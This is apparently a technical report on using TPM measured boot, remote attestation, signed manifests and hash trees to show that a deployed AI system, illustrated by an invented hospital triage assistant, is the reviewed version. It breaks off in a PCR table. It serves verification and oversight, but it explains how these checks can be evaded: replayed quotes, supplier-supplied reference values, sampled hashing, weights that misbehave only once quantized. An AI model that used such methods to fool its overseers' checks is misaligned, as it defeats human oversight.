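# Using TPM measurements and remote attestation to check that a deployed AI system is the version that was reviewed

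## What has to be proved, and the tools for proving it

Remote attestation checks, from a distance, which software a computer has loaded. The computer records a fingerprint of each program as it starts, a protected component signs the record, and a second party compares it with the fingerprints it expects. Network operators use remote attestation to keep compromised machines off their networks, and owners of confidential data use it to decide which servers may receive that data. It is also relevant to the oversight of AI systems, because an audit or certification covers one version of a system and the people who rely on it need to know that this version is the one running.

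People who rely on a review usually have little evidence that the deployed system is the one that was reviewed. The review ends in a document that names a product and a version number. If the supplier later swaps in a cheaper model, edits the prompt or disables a rule, the certificate, the contract and the product's "about" screen will still show the approved version. The same mismatch can occur without any intent to deceive, such as when an engineer fixes an urgent fault and forgets to tell the reviewer.

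Even good logs do not close this gap. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who has told a regulator that its service runs a particular audited model. The service keeps a signed, append-only record of everything it does, but every field in that record comes from the same software whose identity is in doubt. If the operator replaces the model or switches off a safety filter, the record can stay complete and correctly signed while describing a system that is no longer running. The signature shows that some program held the signing key, but not which one. Sokolov offers no data on how often operators do this, but the argument does not need any, because a log of this kind looks the same whether or not the operator has changed the system.

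The remedy is evidence from a layer below the software that the operator controls.

### A triage assistant

Take an invented example, a referral-triage assistant at a hospital. (The hospital, the supplier and the figures are all made up.) Family doctors send in referral letters, and the assistant sorts them into urgent, soon and routine so that specialists read the worrying ones first. It runs on one server in the hospital's machine room. The server has a security chip called a TPM, of which more below, and the supplier's engineers maintain the machine remotely. An independent reviewer has examined and approved:

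- an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each, which makes 140 GB of files;
- a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every letter;
- a rule file that overrides the model in certain cases, with lines such as "any letter that mentions coughing up blood is urgent";
- a test set of 300 old letters with the specialists' agreed answers, on which the assistant had to do well enough.

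The reviewed version is the exact set of files and settings that the reviewer examined and approved. A manifest, which is a signed list with a fingerprint for each component, has to name all of them, including the many smaller items.

Storing the parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the model to 35 GB and let the supplier use much cheaper hardware. The assistant would probably still sort most letters the same way. Deleting the line about coughing up blood would remove a few dozen bytes from a 140 GB system. Hospital staff would be unlikely to notice either change until a patient had waited too long.

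Both changes leave the program untouched. Much of what an AI system does depends on material loaded or edited after the program is built: prompts, rules, lists of tools, and the decoding settings that control how the model picks each word. This report calls that runtime-defined behaviour, and a check that covers only program files will miss it.

### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is the rule file or the full 140 GB of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. So if the reviewer and the hospital each hash their own copy of the weights and get the same number, they can treat the copies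 as identical. A measurement is a hash of a component, taken before the machine uses it. Comparing hashes doesn't show how much two files differ, so correcting a typo in the prompt produces as complete a mismatch as replacing the model.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message was signed with that private key and has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. If the triage software signs a statement that it is version 2.1, the hospital learns only that something with the key signed the statement.

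A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component outside the ordinary software that holds the measurements and signs reports about them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the specification, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. TPMs vary in how well they resist attack. Some are separate chips in tamper-resistant packages, others run as firmware inside the main processor, and cloud providers offer virtual ones in software that runs beneath the customer's machine. A pure software emulator is useful for development but has no more protection than any other program. The hospital's server has a separate chip.

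Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, that a TPM relies on another component to supply the values it records. Evidence from a TPM therefore comes from the chip and that component together. In the example, the chip receives at most a purported 32-byte hash of the 140 GB of weights from a program, never the weights themselves.

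### The extend operation

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM computes

$$PCR_{new} = H(PCR_{old} \,\|\, m)$$

where *m* is the new measurement, the double bar joins the two values end to end, and *H* is the hash function. The registers that record start-up begin at zero, so after three measurements the content is $H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3)$. A single 32-byte register can absorb any number of measurements this way, and its final value depends on each of them and on their order.

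A toy example with small numbers shows how order affects the result. Instead of using a hash function, it multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system) has the measurement 12, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) has the measurement 30. If the register starts at 0 and the bootloader comes first, the register goes to 12 and then to the remainder of 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which is 17. If the kernel comes first, the register goes to 30 and then to the remainder of 7 × 30 + 12 = 222, which is 28. Order matters for security because a program that runs early can tamper with whatever loads after it.

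The toy example also shows what a real hash function adds. Suppose someone installs a different bootloader, with measurement 50, but wants the register to end at the approved 17. They can hide the change with one extra extend, using the value 55, because 7 × 50 + 55 = 405, which leaves a remainder of 17. With SHA-256, a forger has no such shortcut and would have to try about $2^{256}$ values, which is infeasible.

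Nor does the TPM offer a command that subtracts a measurement from these registers. Restarting the machine does return them to zero, but the firmware then begins measuring again and the foreign bootloader goes back on the record. (A few other registers do allow software to reset them while the machine runs, so the choice of registers matters.)

### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, the firmware checks the digital signature on each boot component against certificates it holds, and it will not run a component that fails. Measured boot records what is loaded but does not block anything. Each stage hashes the next one and extends a PCR with the result before handing over control, so the registers reflect whatever state the machine ends up in, including a bad one.

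Secure boot does not show which version of the software is running, because it accepts any release with an acceptable signature, including last year's or one with a known vulnerability. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) describes how BlackLotus, malware that starts before the operating system, got past secure boot by exploiting a vulnerable bootloader that still carried a valid signature. The paper adds that people often disable or misconfigure secure boot, for example to keep old software working. Measured boot would at least have recorded the vulnerable bootloader's hash, which differs from that of the current release.

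Software can be trusted to report on other software when each layer is measured before it runs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three layers, in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. Their condition is that the bootloader must have no way to alter the measurement of itself. The TPM's extend operation meets this condition because it adds entries to the record without allowing earlier ones to be removed. A hostile bootloader on the hospital's server could load a modified kernel and send the TPM the approved kernel's hash, but it could not remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before the bootloader ran. If the record shows an unknown bootloader, the entries after it cannot be trusted.

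The code that runs first is usually called the root of trust for measurement. No earlier code exists to measure it, so outsiders have to trust what its manufacturer says about it.

Measured boot also records each component only as it was when it loaded. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues' survey of firmware attacks includes malware that changes code in memory after the signature check has passed, and a hash taken at load time would also miss this change. The ordinary chain of measurements stops around the point where the operating system takes over, so it doesn't cover the weights, the prompt or the rules. Sokolov notes that measuring the model itself is an engineering commitment that not every deployment makes today.

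### Quotes, nonces, event logs and keys

An outsider needs the register values from the hospital's server in a form that the server's own software cannot fake. The TPM provides this as a quote, which is a signed statement of selected PCR values and some data from the requester. The tutorial *TPM2 Quote* explains that the TPM actually signs a hash of the values. The server sends the values alongside, unsigned, and the recipient hashes them and checks the result against the signed hash.

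The data from the asking party is normally a nonce, a fresh random number that lets the recipient confirm the TPM signed after the request went out. Without it, the supplier could save a good quote from the week of the review and send it out for years. Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting estimate of time "rough". It is rough because the signature is new, but the measurements it covers may date from the last restart, which on a hospital server could be months ago. The machine's state can also change just after the TPM has signed.

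When a PCR value differs from the expected one, the value alone does not show whether the cause is a new kernel or one changed boot option. So the machine also keeps an event log, an ordered list of the individual measurements with a description of each. The recipient repeats the extend operations in order and checks that they produce the quoted values. The log needs no signature, because an altered, missing or reordered entry would produce different values. When the quote does not match the approved values, the hospital can use the log to find the entry that differs.

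A quote relies on two keys. The endorsement key identifies one particular TPM, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The attestation key signs the quotes. The TPM will not use the attestation key to sign outside data that imitates a quote, so software on the server cannot write its own quote and have the chip sign it. Keeping the two keys separate protects privacy, because if a single identity key made every signature, different recipients could pool their records about one machine. However, the recipient then has to establish that the attestation key is in the right TPM. Usually, the recipient encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key, and the TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys.

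These keys have so far used RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces replacements in Version 185: ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. Servers already installed most likely have chips that predate these replacements.

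In a small experiment, Sokolov simulated a measured boot on an emulated TPM and put a digest representing the AI model into one of the registers. With the right digest and a fresh nonce, the quote passed. When he used a different digest to represent a swapped model, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected value. A valid signature is therefore not enough, and someone must also compare the values. When he answered a new nonce with the earlier quote, the freshness check failed. He ran the experiment on one workstation without TPM hardware and never hashed an actual model file, so it shows that the checks work together but gives little evidence of how they would work on a real server.

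### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in such an exchange. They call the signed material a machine sends "evidence" and the judgement that comes back an "attestation result". Five of their roles matter most here.

| Role | Task | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The hospital's server: the TPM plus the firmware and software that feed it measurements |
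| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values and issues a result | A checking service that the hospital's security team runs on a separate machine |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The hospital's referral system, which sends letters to the assistant only after a good result |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the TPM and the server, through their certificates |
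| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The independent reviewer, who recorded them for the reviewed version |

The supplier is deliberately left out of the right-hand column, although its engineers control the server. The architecture lets one organisation hold several roles, and in many cases the reference values are expected to come from a manufacturer. This is sensible for firmware, since the manufacturer knows best what it shipped, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit. A supplier that provided its own reference values could send the hospital the hashes of the 4-bit model, and the server would then pass every check while running a model the reviewer never saw. A supplier that ran the verifier could skip the comparison altogether.

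Reference values, the known-good measurements, need rules for their use. Birkholz and colleagues separate two sets of rules. The verifier's owner decides which evidence is acceptable, and the relying party's owner decides what to do with the result. Suppose the server reports the approved weights, prompt and rules but a kernel one security patch newer than the reviewed one. The security team can have the verifier report exactly that, but someone with clinical responsibility should decide whether letters keep going to the assistant or go to a human for the day. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about the system, which attestation informs.

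### Trusted execution environments

If the hospital rented a cloud machine instead of owning a server, the TPM would normally be a virtual one controlled by the cloud provider. Cloud customers can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor shields so that software outside it cannot read or change what is inside. Intel's SGX shields part of a single program. Newer designs such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield a whole virtual machine running an ordinary operating system, known as a confidential virtual machine. A TPM records what a server loaded but does not stop the server's administrator from reading its memory.

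*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works on Intel TDX. When the host creates the virtual machine, a trusted Intel module measures its components. On request, the processor produces a report that covers those measurements, the Intel module and some data added by the virtual machine, which can include a nonce. A separate protected program checks that the report is authentic and turns it into a signed quote for outside verifiers. Much as with a TPM, the verifier then checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurements with reference values.

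The measurement at creation cannot cover what the virtual machine loads later, such as the weights or the rule file. TDX therefore gives each virtual machine four runtime measurement registers, the cloud counterpart of PCRs. Software inside the virtual machine can extend these registers but cannot set them directly. The formula for extending them is the same as for PCRs, but with the longer SHA-384 hash. Some TEEs, such as SEV-SNP, lack these registers. SEV-SNP reports a measurement from launch, and cloud providers commonly add a virtual TPM to record what loads afterward.

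A 70-billion-parameter model also needs graphics processors to run at a useful speed, and by default these are outside the main processor's protection. Some recent ones, including NVIDIA's H100, can attest to their own firmware and configuration, and the virtual machine has to check that attestation before relying on them. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a working system from TDX and an H100 and report an overhead below 11% for common operations, so performance need not be the obstacle. Their security claims assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, for example by tapping the memory bus or swapping the graphics processor.

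### Three separate questions

Showing that the hospital is running the approved system means answering three questions that need different evidence, so a matching quote is not enough by itself.

Measurements show which files the machine loaded, but they cover only the files that the chain of measurements reaches, as they were when loaded. If the chain ends at the kernel, the measurements can match perfectly no matter what prompt the AI system uses.

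Keys and certificates show which machine loaded the software. A manufacturer's endorsement covers every genuine device it has made, but as Birkholz and colleagues observe, a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, even if others are healthy. The hospital also wants to know which machine is answering, because a server in the supplier's office could run the reviewed version and answer every challenge while a different machine read the letters.

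Evidence of how the system behaves comes from the reviewer's work, including the 300 test letters, not from a hash. Its value depends on how representative those letters are. The approved files on the right server can still missort a letter unlike any of the 300, and if the model picks its words with some randomness, the same letter may get different answers on different days. A server that fails the check may still be sorting letters well, perhaps better than before. The hospital learns from the mismatch that the review no longer covers what is running, and somebody then has to find out what changed.

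## Listing and hashing everything the review covered

A verifier can detect a change only in components that somebody hashed at the time of the review. The reviewer therefore has to make the manifest while the reviewed copy is still available. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an official security guide, already gives operators similar advice. It recommends hashing each release of the model and the system around it, and keeping configurations, data and tests under version control along with the code.

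People tend to sign the large files and skip the small ones. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common kind of deployment in which the signature covers the weights or the packaged program, but templates and configuration files can still be edited. An attacker can then change the model's behavior by editing a template, without invalidating any signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs blocks that attack.

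### The components

If the triage assistant can also search the hospital's referral guidelines, fetch a patient's recent blood tests and read the appointment calendar, its manifest needs at least twelve entries for the running system.

| Hash | Component | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Weights: the model's learned numbers | The supplier could install the 4-bit copy, or another model altogether |
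| h2 | Adapter: a small file of extra weights that adjusts the main ones | Further training could move the line between urgent and soon while h1 stays the same |
| h3 | Tokenizer: converts text into the numbered fragments that the model reads | The same letter could reach the model as different fragments, with drug names garbled |
| h4 | Chat template: puts the prompt and the letter between the markers that the model expects | An edited template could add an instruction that is not in the prompt file |
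| h5 | Inference program and its libraries: run the model and apply the rules | A new version could cut long letters short or skip the rule file |
| h6 | Decoding settings | More randomness could put a borderline letter in a different category on each run |
| h7 | Environment variables: values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts | One variable could point the program to another rule file while the approved one sits untouched on the disk |
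| h8 | System prompt | "If unsure, choose urgent" could become "if unsure, choose routine" |
| h9 | Rules and filters | The line about coughing up blood could disappear |
| h10 | Tool list and permissions | An assistant that could only read the calendar could gain the right to change it |
| h11 | Retrieval index: a searchable store of reference passages | The model could be consulting last year's guidelines |
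| h12 | Fetching program and its limits | The model could see one blood test instead of twenty |

The triage assistant has no adapter, but the manifest should still have an adapter entry that reads "none". Otherwise the supplier could add one later and every listed hash would still match. IBM's *Signature verification* page similarly requires users of its signed models to make sure, before checking the signature, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

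Environment variables are easy to forget because they aren't files. Rebuilding the assistant on an empty machine from the listed items alone, with the outside network blocked, can reveal missing items. If the assistant fails to start, or sorts the test letters differently, the list is incomplete. A successful rebuild is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a variable left unset on the empty machine can still be set on the hospital's server.

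### Which copy of the weights

The entry for the weights has to be the hash of the file that runs. Developers usually sign and release full-precision weights, but many users run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the signed original. Of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 198 fell within the study's scope. By a generous count, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of these. But none of the 198 recorded the build environment (the compiler, the processor type and the floating-point settings), so none met the study's standard for an independent rebuild.

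The build environment matters because two rebuilds can produce different bytes even when nobody has tampered with either. Quantization searches for the best scale factor for each small block of weights. Some processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently from two separate steps. When two scale factors are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. In Liu and Tsai's main comparison, turning off fusing with one compiler setting made the outputs identical across the two platforms.

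Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. The information on the public model cards was enough to rebuild one. When they added the compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, seven matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. They never matched the eighth, which came from an older release. All four repositories belong to a single publisher, so the success rate may not carry over to others. The calibration file records which weights matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, the values differed slightly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that store its weights. A manifest that claims to link a copy to its original therefore has to include the hash of the calibration file that was actually used, along with the source weights, the recipe, the build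 environment, the tokenizer and the chat template.

The hospital can avoid most of this by having the reviewer test the same file that will run. The manifest then needs only that file's hash, and nobody has to rebuild anything. The link to the original matters if the hospital also wants to rely on someone else's evaluation of the 16-bit model. Even then, a perfect rebuild would only confirm where the 4-bit copy came from, and somebody would still have to test whether it sorts letters as well as the original.

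The same question applies to the inference program if the reviewer read its source code, because the server runs a compiled version. The tools for answering it are more developed in this case. Liu and Tsai cite rebuild tests in which more than 96% of the packages in a release of Debian, a Linux distribution, were byte-for-byte identical.

### Material that arrives after the review

The reviewer cannot hash material that does not exist at the time of the review, such as future referral letters, patient records, search results and conversation history. The manifest can cover the program that fetches this material and the limits on what it fetches: which database it queries, which fields it may read, how many records it returns, how it shortens long texts, and what it does when the database does not respond. In the example, the program returns the patient's twenty latest blood tests. If an engineer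 reduced that to one, the model could no longer detect that a blood count had been falling for six months, even though the weights, the prompt and the rules would all still match the manifest.

If the hospital revises its referral guidelines twice a year, the reviewer can hash a snapshot of the retrieval index and replace the manifest entry at each revision. An index that takes in new documents every hour would soon stop matching any snapshot, so the manifest has to cover the program that adds documents and the list of sources it accepts them from.

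None of this controls what the fetched material contains. A letter may include text that the model treats as an instruction, and the approved system will process it like any other letter. The system can, however, keep a hash of each input and output so that an investigator can later establish which letter produced which answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes recording such hashes in a signed receipt for every request, but warns that the hashed request may differ from the text the model receives, because the program may reformat it first.

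### Canonical formats

Hashes produce false alarms when the same content can be stored as different bytes. Windows editors traditionally end a line with two invisible characters and Linux editors with one, so an engineer who opens the rule file and saves it without editing anything may change its hash. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem in the tool that makes quantized models. It writes the calibration file's path on the maker's disk into the output, so two copies with identical weights can have different hashes.

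The remedy is a canonical format, meaning one agreed way to write each kind of file, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. Tsyrulnikov's receipts use a compact binary format with the entries in a fixed order, and the recipient has to reject duplicates. An optional field records how the model hash was computed, which is useful because a large model usually comes as many files, and joining them in a different order would give a different hash. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) stores the name of the hash algorithm next to every hash.

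But a canonical format must not hide differences in the model's input. The program that reads the rule file ignores an extra blank line, but a language model receives every space and line break in its prompt, and any of them might affect the answer. If the checking software tidied prompts before hashing them, two prompts that lead to different answers could get the same hash. It is safer to put the prompt into canonical form before the review, test the system with that version, and deploy exactly those bytes. An alarm over a changed space is then correct, because the deployed prompt differs from the one that was reviewed.

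### Committing to the test set

The 300 test letters never run on the server, but they belong in the manifest as evidence because the reviewer's approval depends on them. The scoring code belongs there too, because it can change the result. Suppose the assistant agrees with the specialists on 270 letters and is one category off on another 24. It scores 90% if only exact agreement counts, but 94% if a near miss earns half a point. With a pass mark of 92%, the hospital would get the product only under the second scoring rule.

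The third item is the results, letter by letter, together with the hash of the system that produced them. Without that hash, the supplier could attach good results from the 16-bit model to a manifest for the 4-bit one. (A reviewer can still write down the wrong hash. Running the tests in a measured environment would guard against that.)

The reviewer will want to keep the letters secret, because a supplier who knew them could tune the model to pass. Committing to the test set by publishing hashes can still expose it. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a letter, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Suppose the reviewer publishes a separate hash for each letter, to be able to reveal them one at a time, and the supplier has a copy of the hospital's archive of 50,000 old letters. The supplier can hash the whole archive on a laptop in a few seconds, and the 300 matches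 are the test set. The specialists' answers are even easier to recover, because there are only three possible answers and anyone can identify a hashed one in at most three tries.

A single hash over the whole set is much harder to guess, but it fails if the set is a published benchmark or, say, every letter from one particular month. The solution is a salt, a long random number that the reviewer keeps secret and joins to the test set before hashing:

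$$c = H(r \,\|\, T)$$

Here *T* is the test set, *r* is the salt and *c* is the value that the reviewer publishes. With a salt of 256 random bits, the supplier cannot confirm a guess at the letters, even a correct one. The reviewer cannot swap in an easier test set later without finding a second input with the same hash. To open the commitment, the reviewer gives *T* and *r* to a regulator, who recomputes *c*. If each letter has its own salt, the reviewer can reveal one letter without exposing the others. The reviewer has to store the salts safely, because nobody can check the commitment without them.

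### The hash tree

The manifest now has fifteen hashes: twelve for the running system, plus h13 for the salted test set, h14 for the scoring code and h15 for the results. The reviewer combines them in a hash tree by joining related hashes end to end, hashing each joined string to get a node, and repeating this with the nodes until one value, the root, is left.

```
R   root
├── S   running system
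│   ├── A   model:              h1  h2  h3  h4
│   ├── B   program:            h5  h6  h7
│   ├── C   instructions:       h8  h9  h10
│   └── D   data access:        h11 h12
└── E   review evidence:        h13 h14 h15
```

C is the hash of h8, h9 and h10 joined together, S is the hash of A, B, C and D, and R is the hash of S and E. The system has its own node, S, so that the server can compute it from what it loads, without receiving the secret test letters. The results file records S.

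Suppose someone changes one line of the system prompt. The hash h8 becomes h8′, which in turn changes C to C′, S to S′ and R to R′. The other 18 of the 22 values in the tree stay the same. Anyone with both trees can find the change by following the differing values down from the root through S and C to h8. They can also tell that nobody has repeated the tests, because E is unchanged and its results file still refers to S, while the server now computes S′.

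With only fifteen entries, a plain signed list would detect the same change. The tree is more useful when an outsider may see only part of the system. Suppose a patients' group wants to confirm that the rule about coughing up blood was in the reviewed version, but the supplier treats the prompt as a trade secret. The supplier can hand over the rule file and six hashes: h8, h10, A, B, D and E. The group hashes the file to get h9, computes C, S and R in turn, and compares R with the published root. (If the prompt is short or predictable, h8 needs a salt as well.)

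The weights can have a tree of their own, built over small blocks of the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning often changes only some of a model's parameters, so re-measuring everything after each update wastes effort. With a tree, the supplier rehashes the changed blocks and the nodes above them. It may be tempting to save time on the checking side too, by testing a random sample of blocks. Liu and Tsai work out how well this does. When a sample covers *k* of *N* blocks and *m* blocks have changed, the chance of catching at least one is

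$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

which is at most *km*/*N*. If the 140 GB file consists of 140,000 blocks of 1 MB and one of them has changed, a check of 1,400 blocks has a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling does worst against small, targeted edits, so the hospital should have the whole file hashed.

### Signatures and the transparency log

Both the supplier and the reviewer should sign the root. The supplier's signature confirms that it ships these files, so it cannot later claim that the reviewer looked at the wrong build. The reviewer's signature confirms that these are the files under review. The supplier's signature alone is not enough, for the same reason that the supplier should not provide its own reference values. The reviewer's private key therefore has to stay off any machine that the supplier maintains.

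The signed root then goes into a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from without detection. The log is usually a hash tree too, and its operator regularly publishes a signed root for all entries so far, with a proof that it extends the previous root. If the operator deleted or edited an old entry, the proof would fail. The hospital can then be confident that a regulator sees the same manifest, and that nobody wrote it after a complaint and backdated it. Only the root and the signatures need to be in the log, so the prompt and the rules can remain private. An approved change to the system adds a new entry, and the old one stays.

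The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that publication in a log does not mean anyone has looked at the software, and argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. A hash shows that two things are the same, so if the reviewer approved a bad model, a match shows that the hospital is running that bad model. Liu and Tsai describe an attack that exploits this, in which the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. Nobody tampers with the quantization, so an independent rebuild gives the same bytes and every hash matches. Only a reviewer who tested the quantized copy would have a chance of noticing the problem.

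### A proposal for grant evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies a manifest of this kind to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to it. Applicants and appeal boards want evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it had declared. In the design, the agency signs a reference manifest containing hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and runtime software, and places it in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, and a verifier independent of the agency compares the reported measurement with the manifest. For each application, the system also signs a bundle containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the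 full model input and the output.

Bicakci has only proposed this, without reporting a prototype or measurements, and advises agencies to measure the overhead in their own setting.

The four hashes also leave gaps. The manifest has no separate entry for decoding settings or the tokenizer. It also omits the program that strips hidden text from applications, which runs outside the protected environment and determines what the model reads. To repeat that step, an auditor would need to know which version of the program the agency used. The published rubric hash has no salt, so an applicant could use it to confirm that a leaked draft was the real rubric. These gaps would all be easy to fix. A harder problem, which Bicakci raises, is that an agency maintaining its own manifest has a conflict of interest. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the manifest, but leaves open how to set one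 up.

### Existing formats and their gaps

A reviewer today can write such a manifest in two main kinds of format, one from model publishing and one from remote attestation.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which one signature covers a list of files and their hashes. The files can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. IBM also signs models, but calls the feature experimental.

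A reviewer could put the prompt, the rules and a file of decoding settings in the same folder and sign them all. The signature would not cover anything outside the folder, such as a setting that an engineer types in when starting the program or the calendar permissions that the assistant holds on another system. Fields for richer information, such as the training data or compliance documents, were still planned when the format came out. People also have to check the signatures. OpenSSF recommends checking them every time someone uses the model, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement is still manual on the servers that download and run models.

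The second is CoRIM, which *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines as a standard way to give reference values to a verifier. Several organisations can each supply the values for the component they know best, and a manifest can carry more than one signature. Both features suit an AI system, where the server maker knows the firmware and the reviewer knows the prompt. CoRIM is still a draft, though it has reached its working group's last call for comments. Its detailed profiles so far include an IETF draft for Intel products and *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (2026), both of which deal with hardware.

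Nothing equivalent is in place for AI models. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a slide deck from the certificate company DigiCert, Trzupek lists reference-value formats for weights and adapters as a gap that standards bodies still have to fill. DigiCert sells attestation services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the current drafts support the point. Messous defines fields for a model hash, a hash of the input policy, the interfaces an agent may call and a list of its software, and mentions prompts and tools only as possible later additions. That draft is one person's proposal and was set to expire in August 2026. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), also an individual draft, covers quantization. According to Liu and Tsai, it records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, but does not require the calibration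 file or describe the build environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

In the meantime, the hospital's reviewer could put S into a CoRIM file as an ordinary hash for a verifier to compare. But if S didn't match, another company's verifier would have no standard way to find out which part had changed, because the parts have no agreed names.

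## Measuring the boot chain and fixing the expected register values

The hospital's server can compute S, the part of the manifest's hash tree that covers the running system, but comparing S is useful only if the software that computed it is trustworthy. That software is itself a file on a disk and could be altered, so the chain of measurements has to start with the first code the processor runs and continue through to that file.

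### From power-on to the kernel

Suppose the server is a PC-class machine running Linux with UEFI firmware, the standard start-up software on such machines. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out what this firmware must measure and which register each measurement goes into.

The first code to run has to start the TPM. If it cannot, it has to make the TPM unreachable, reboot the machine, or disable it. Otherwise, a later program could start the TPM and record false measurements. On some servers, the processor hashes this first code and sends the result to PCR 0 before the firmware begins. On others, the first code records its own version number, and no earlier component confirms that the number is correct.

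The first code then measures the rest of the maker's firmware into PCR 0. The firmware records its settings and the list of places it will try to boot from in PCR 1. Before running any program that doesn't come from the maker, it records the secure-boot policy in PCR 7: whether secure boot is on, which certificates it accepts, and the revocation list of programs and certificates it refuses. The first time the firmware uses a certificate to verify a program, it also records that certificate in PCR 7.

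A plug-in card can carry a small program, called an option ROM, that the main processor runs to use the card during start-up. The machine's firmware measures these programs into PCR 2 and their settings into PCR 3. The graphics cards that run the triage model also have firmware for their own processors. The profile only recommends measuring that firmware, and only on cards that support a protocol for reporting it, so PCR 2 can match its expected value while a graphics card runs altered firmware.

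The firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed value, the separator, just before it first tries to start an operating system. The separator is the firmware's last entry in PCRs 0 to 3, so a later program cannot add an entry there and pass it off as the firmware's. If the firmware failed to measure something, it extends the registers with a different value instead, and they can no longer reach their expected contents.

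The firmware then measures the boot loader into PCR 4 and the disk's partition table into PCR 5. If one disk fails to start, the firmware tries the next, and PCR 4 records both attempts. The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to ignore code from a failed attempt, because malicious code could run and then add entries that make its own attempt look like a failure.

The boot loader loads the kernel, a command line of options for the kernel, and the initial file system, which is a small set of programs, held in memory, that finds and unlocks the real disk. The command line needs measuring too, since adding `init=/bin/sh` makes an approved kernel open a command prompt with full rights instead of starting the normal services. The profile places no requirements on boot loaders, but notes that a loader that doesn't measure what it loads breaks the chain.

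### Which register holds what

Each operating system assigns its own uses to the PCRs above PCR 7. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes common practice on Linux without prescribing it. Much of that practice comes from systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. The table also includes GRUB, a widely used boot loader; shim, a small loader that lets Linux distributions start under secure boot; and IMA, a kernel feature that hashes files as programs open them.

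| PCR | Extended by | Contents | Typical reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware | The maker's firmware code and version | Firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware, systemd | Firmware settings, boot order, description of the hardware | New memory, changed setting |
| 2 | Firmware | Option ROMs and other drivers from cards | New card, updated option ROM |
| 3 | Firmware | Settings of those cards | Changed disk array |
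| 4 | Firmware, shim | Boot loader, boot attempts, and the kernel if it starts as a UEFI program | Loader or kernel update |
| 5 | Firmware, systemd | Partition table, boot loader configuration | Added or resized partition |
| 6 | Firmware | Whatever the server's maker chooses | Varies |
| 7 | Firmware, shim | Secure-boot policy and the certificates used | Updated revocation list |
| 8 | GRUB | GRUB commands and the kernel command line | Edited boot menu |
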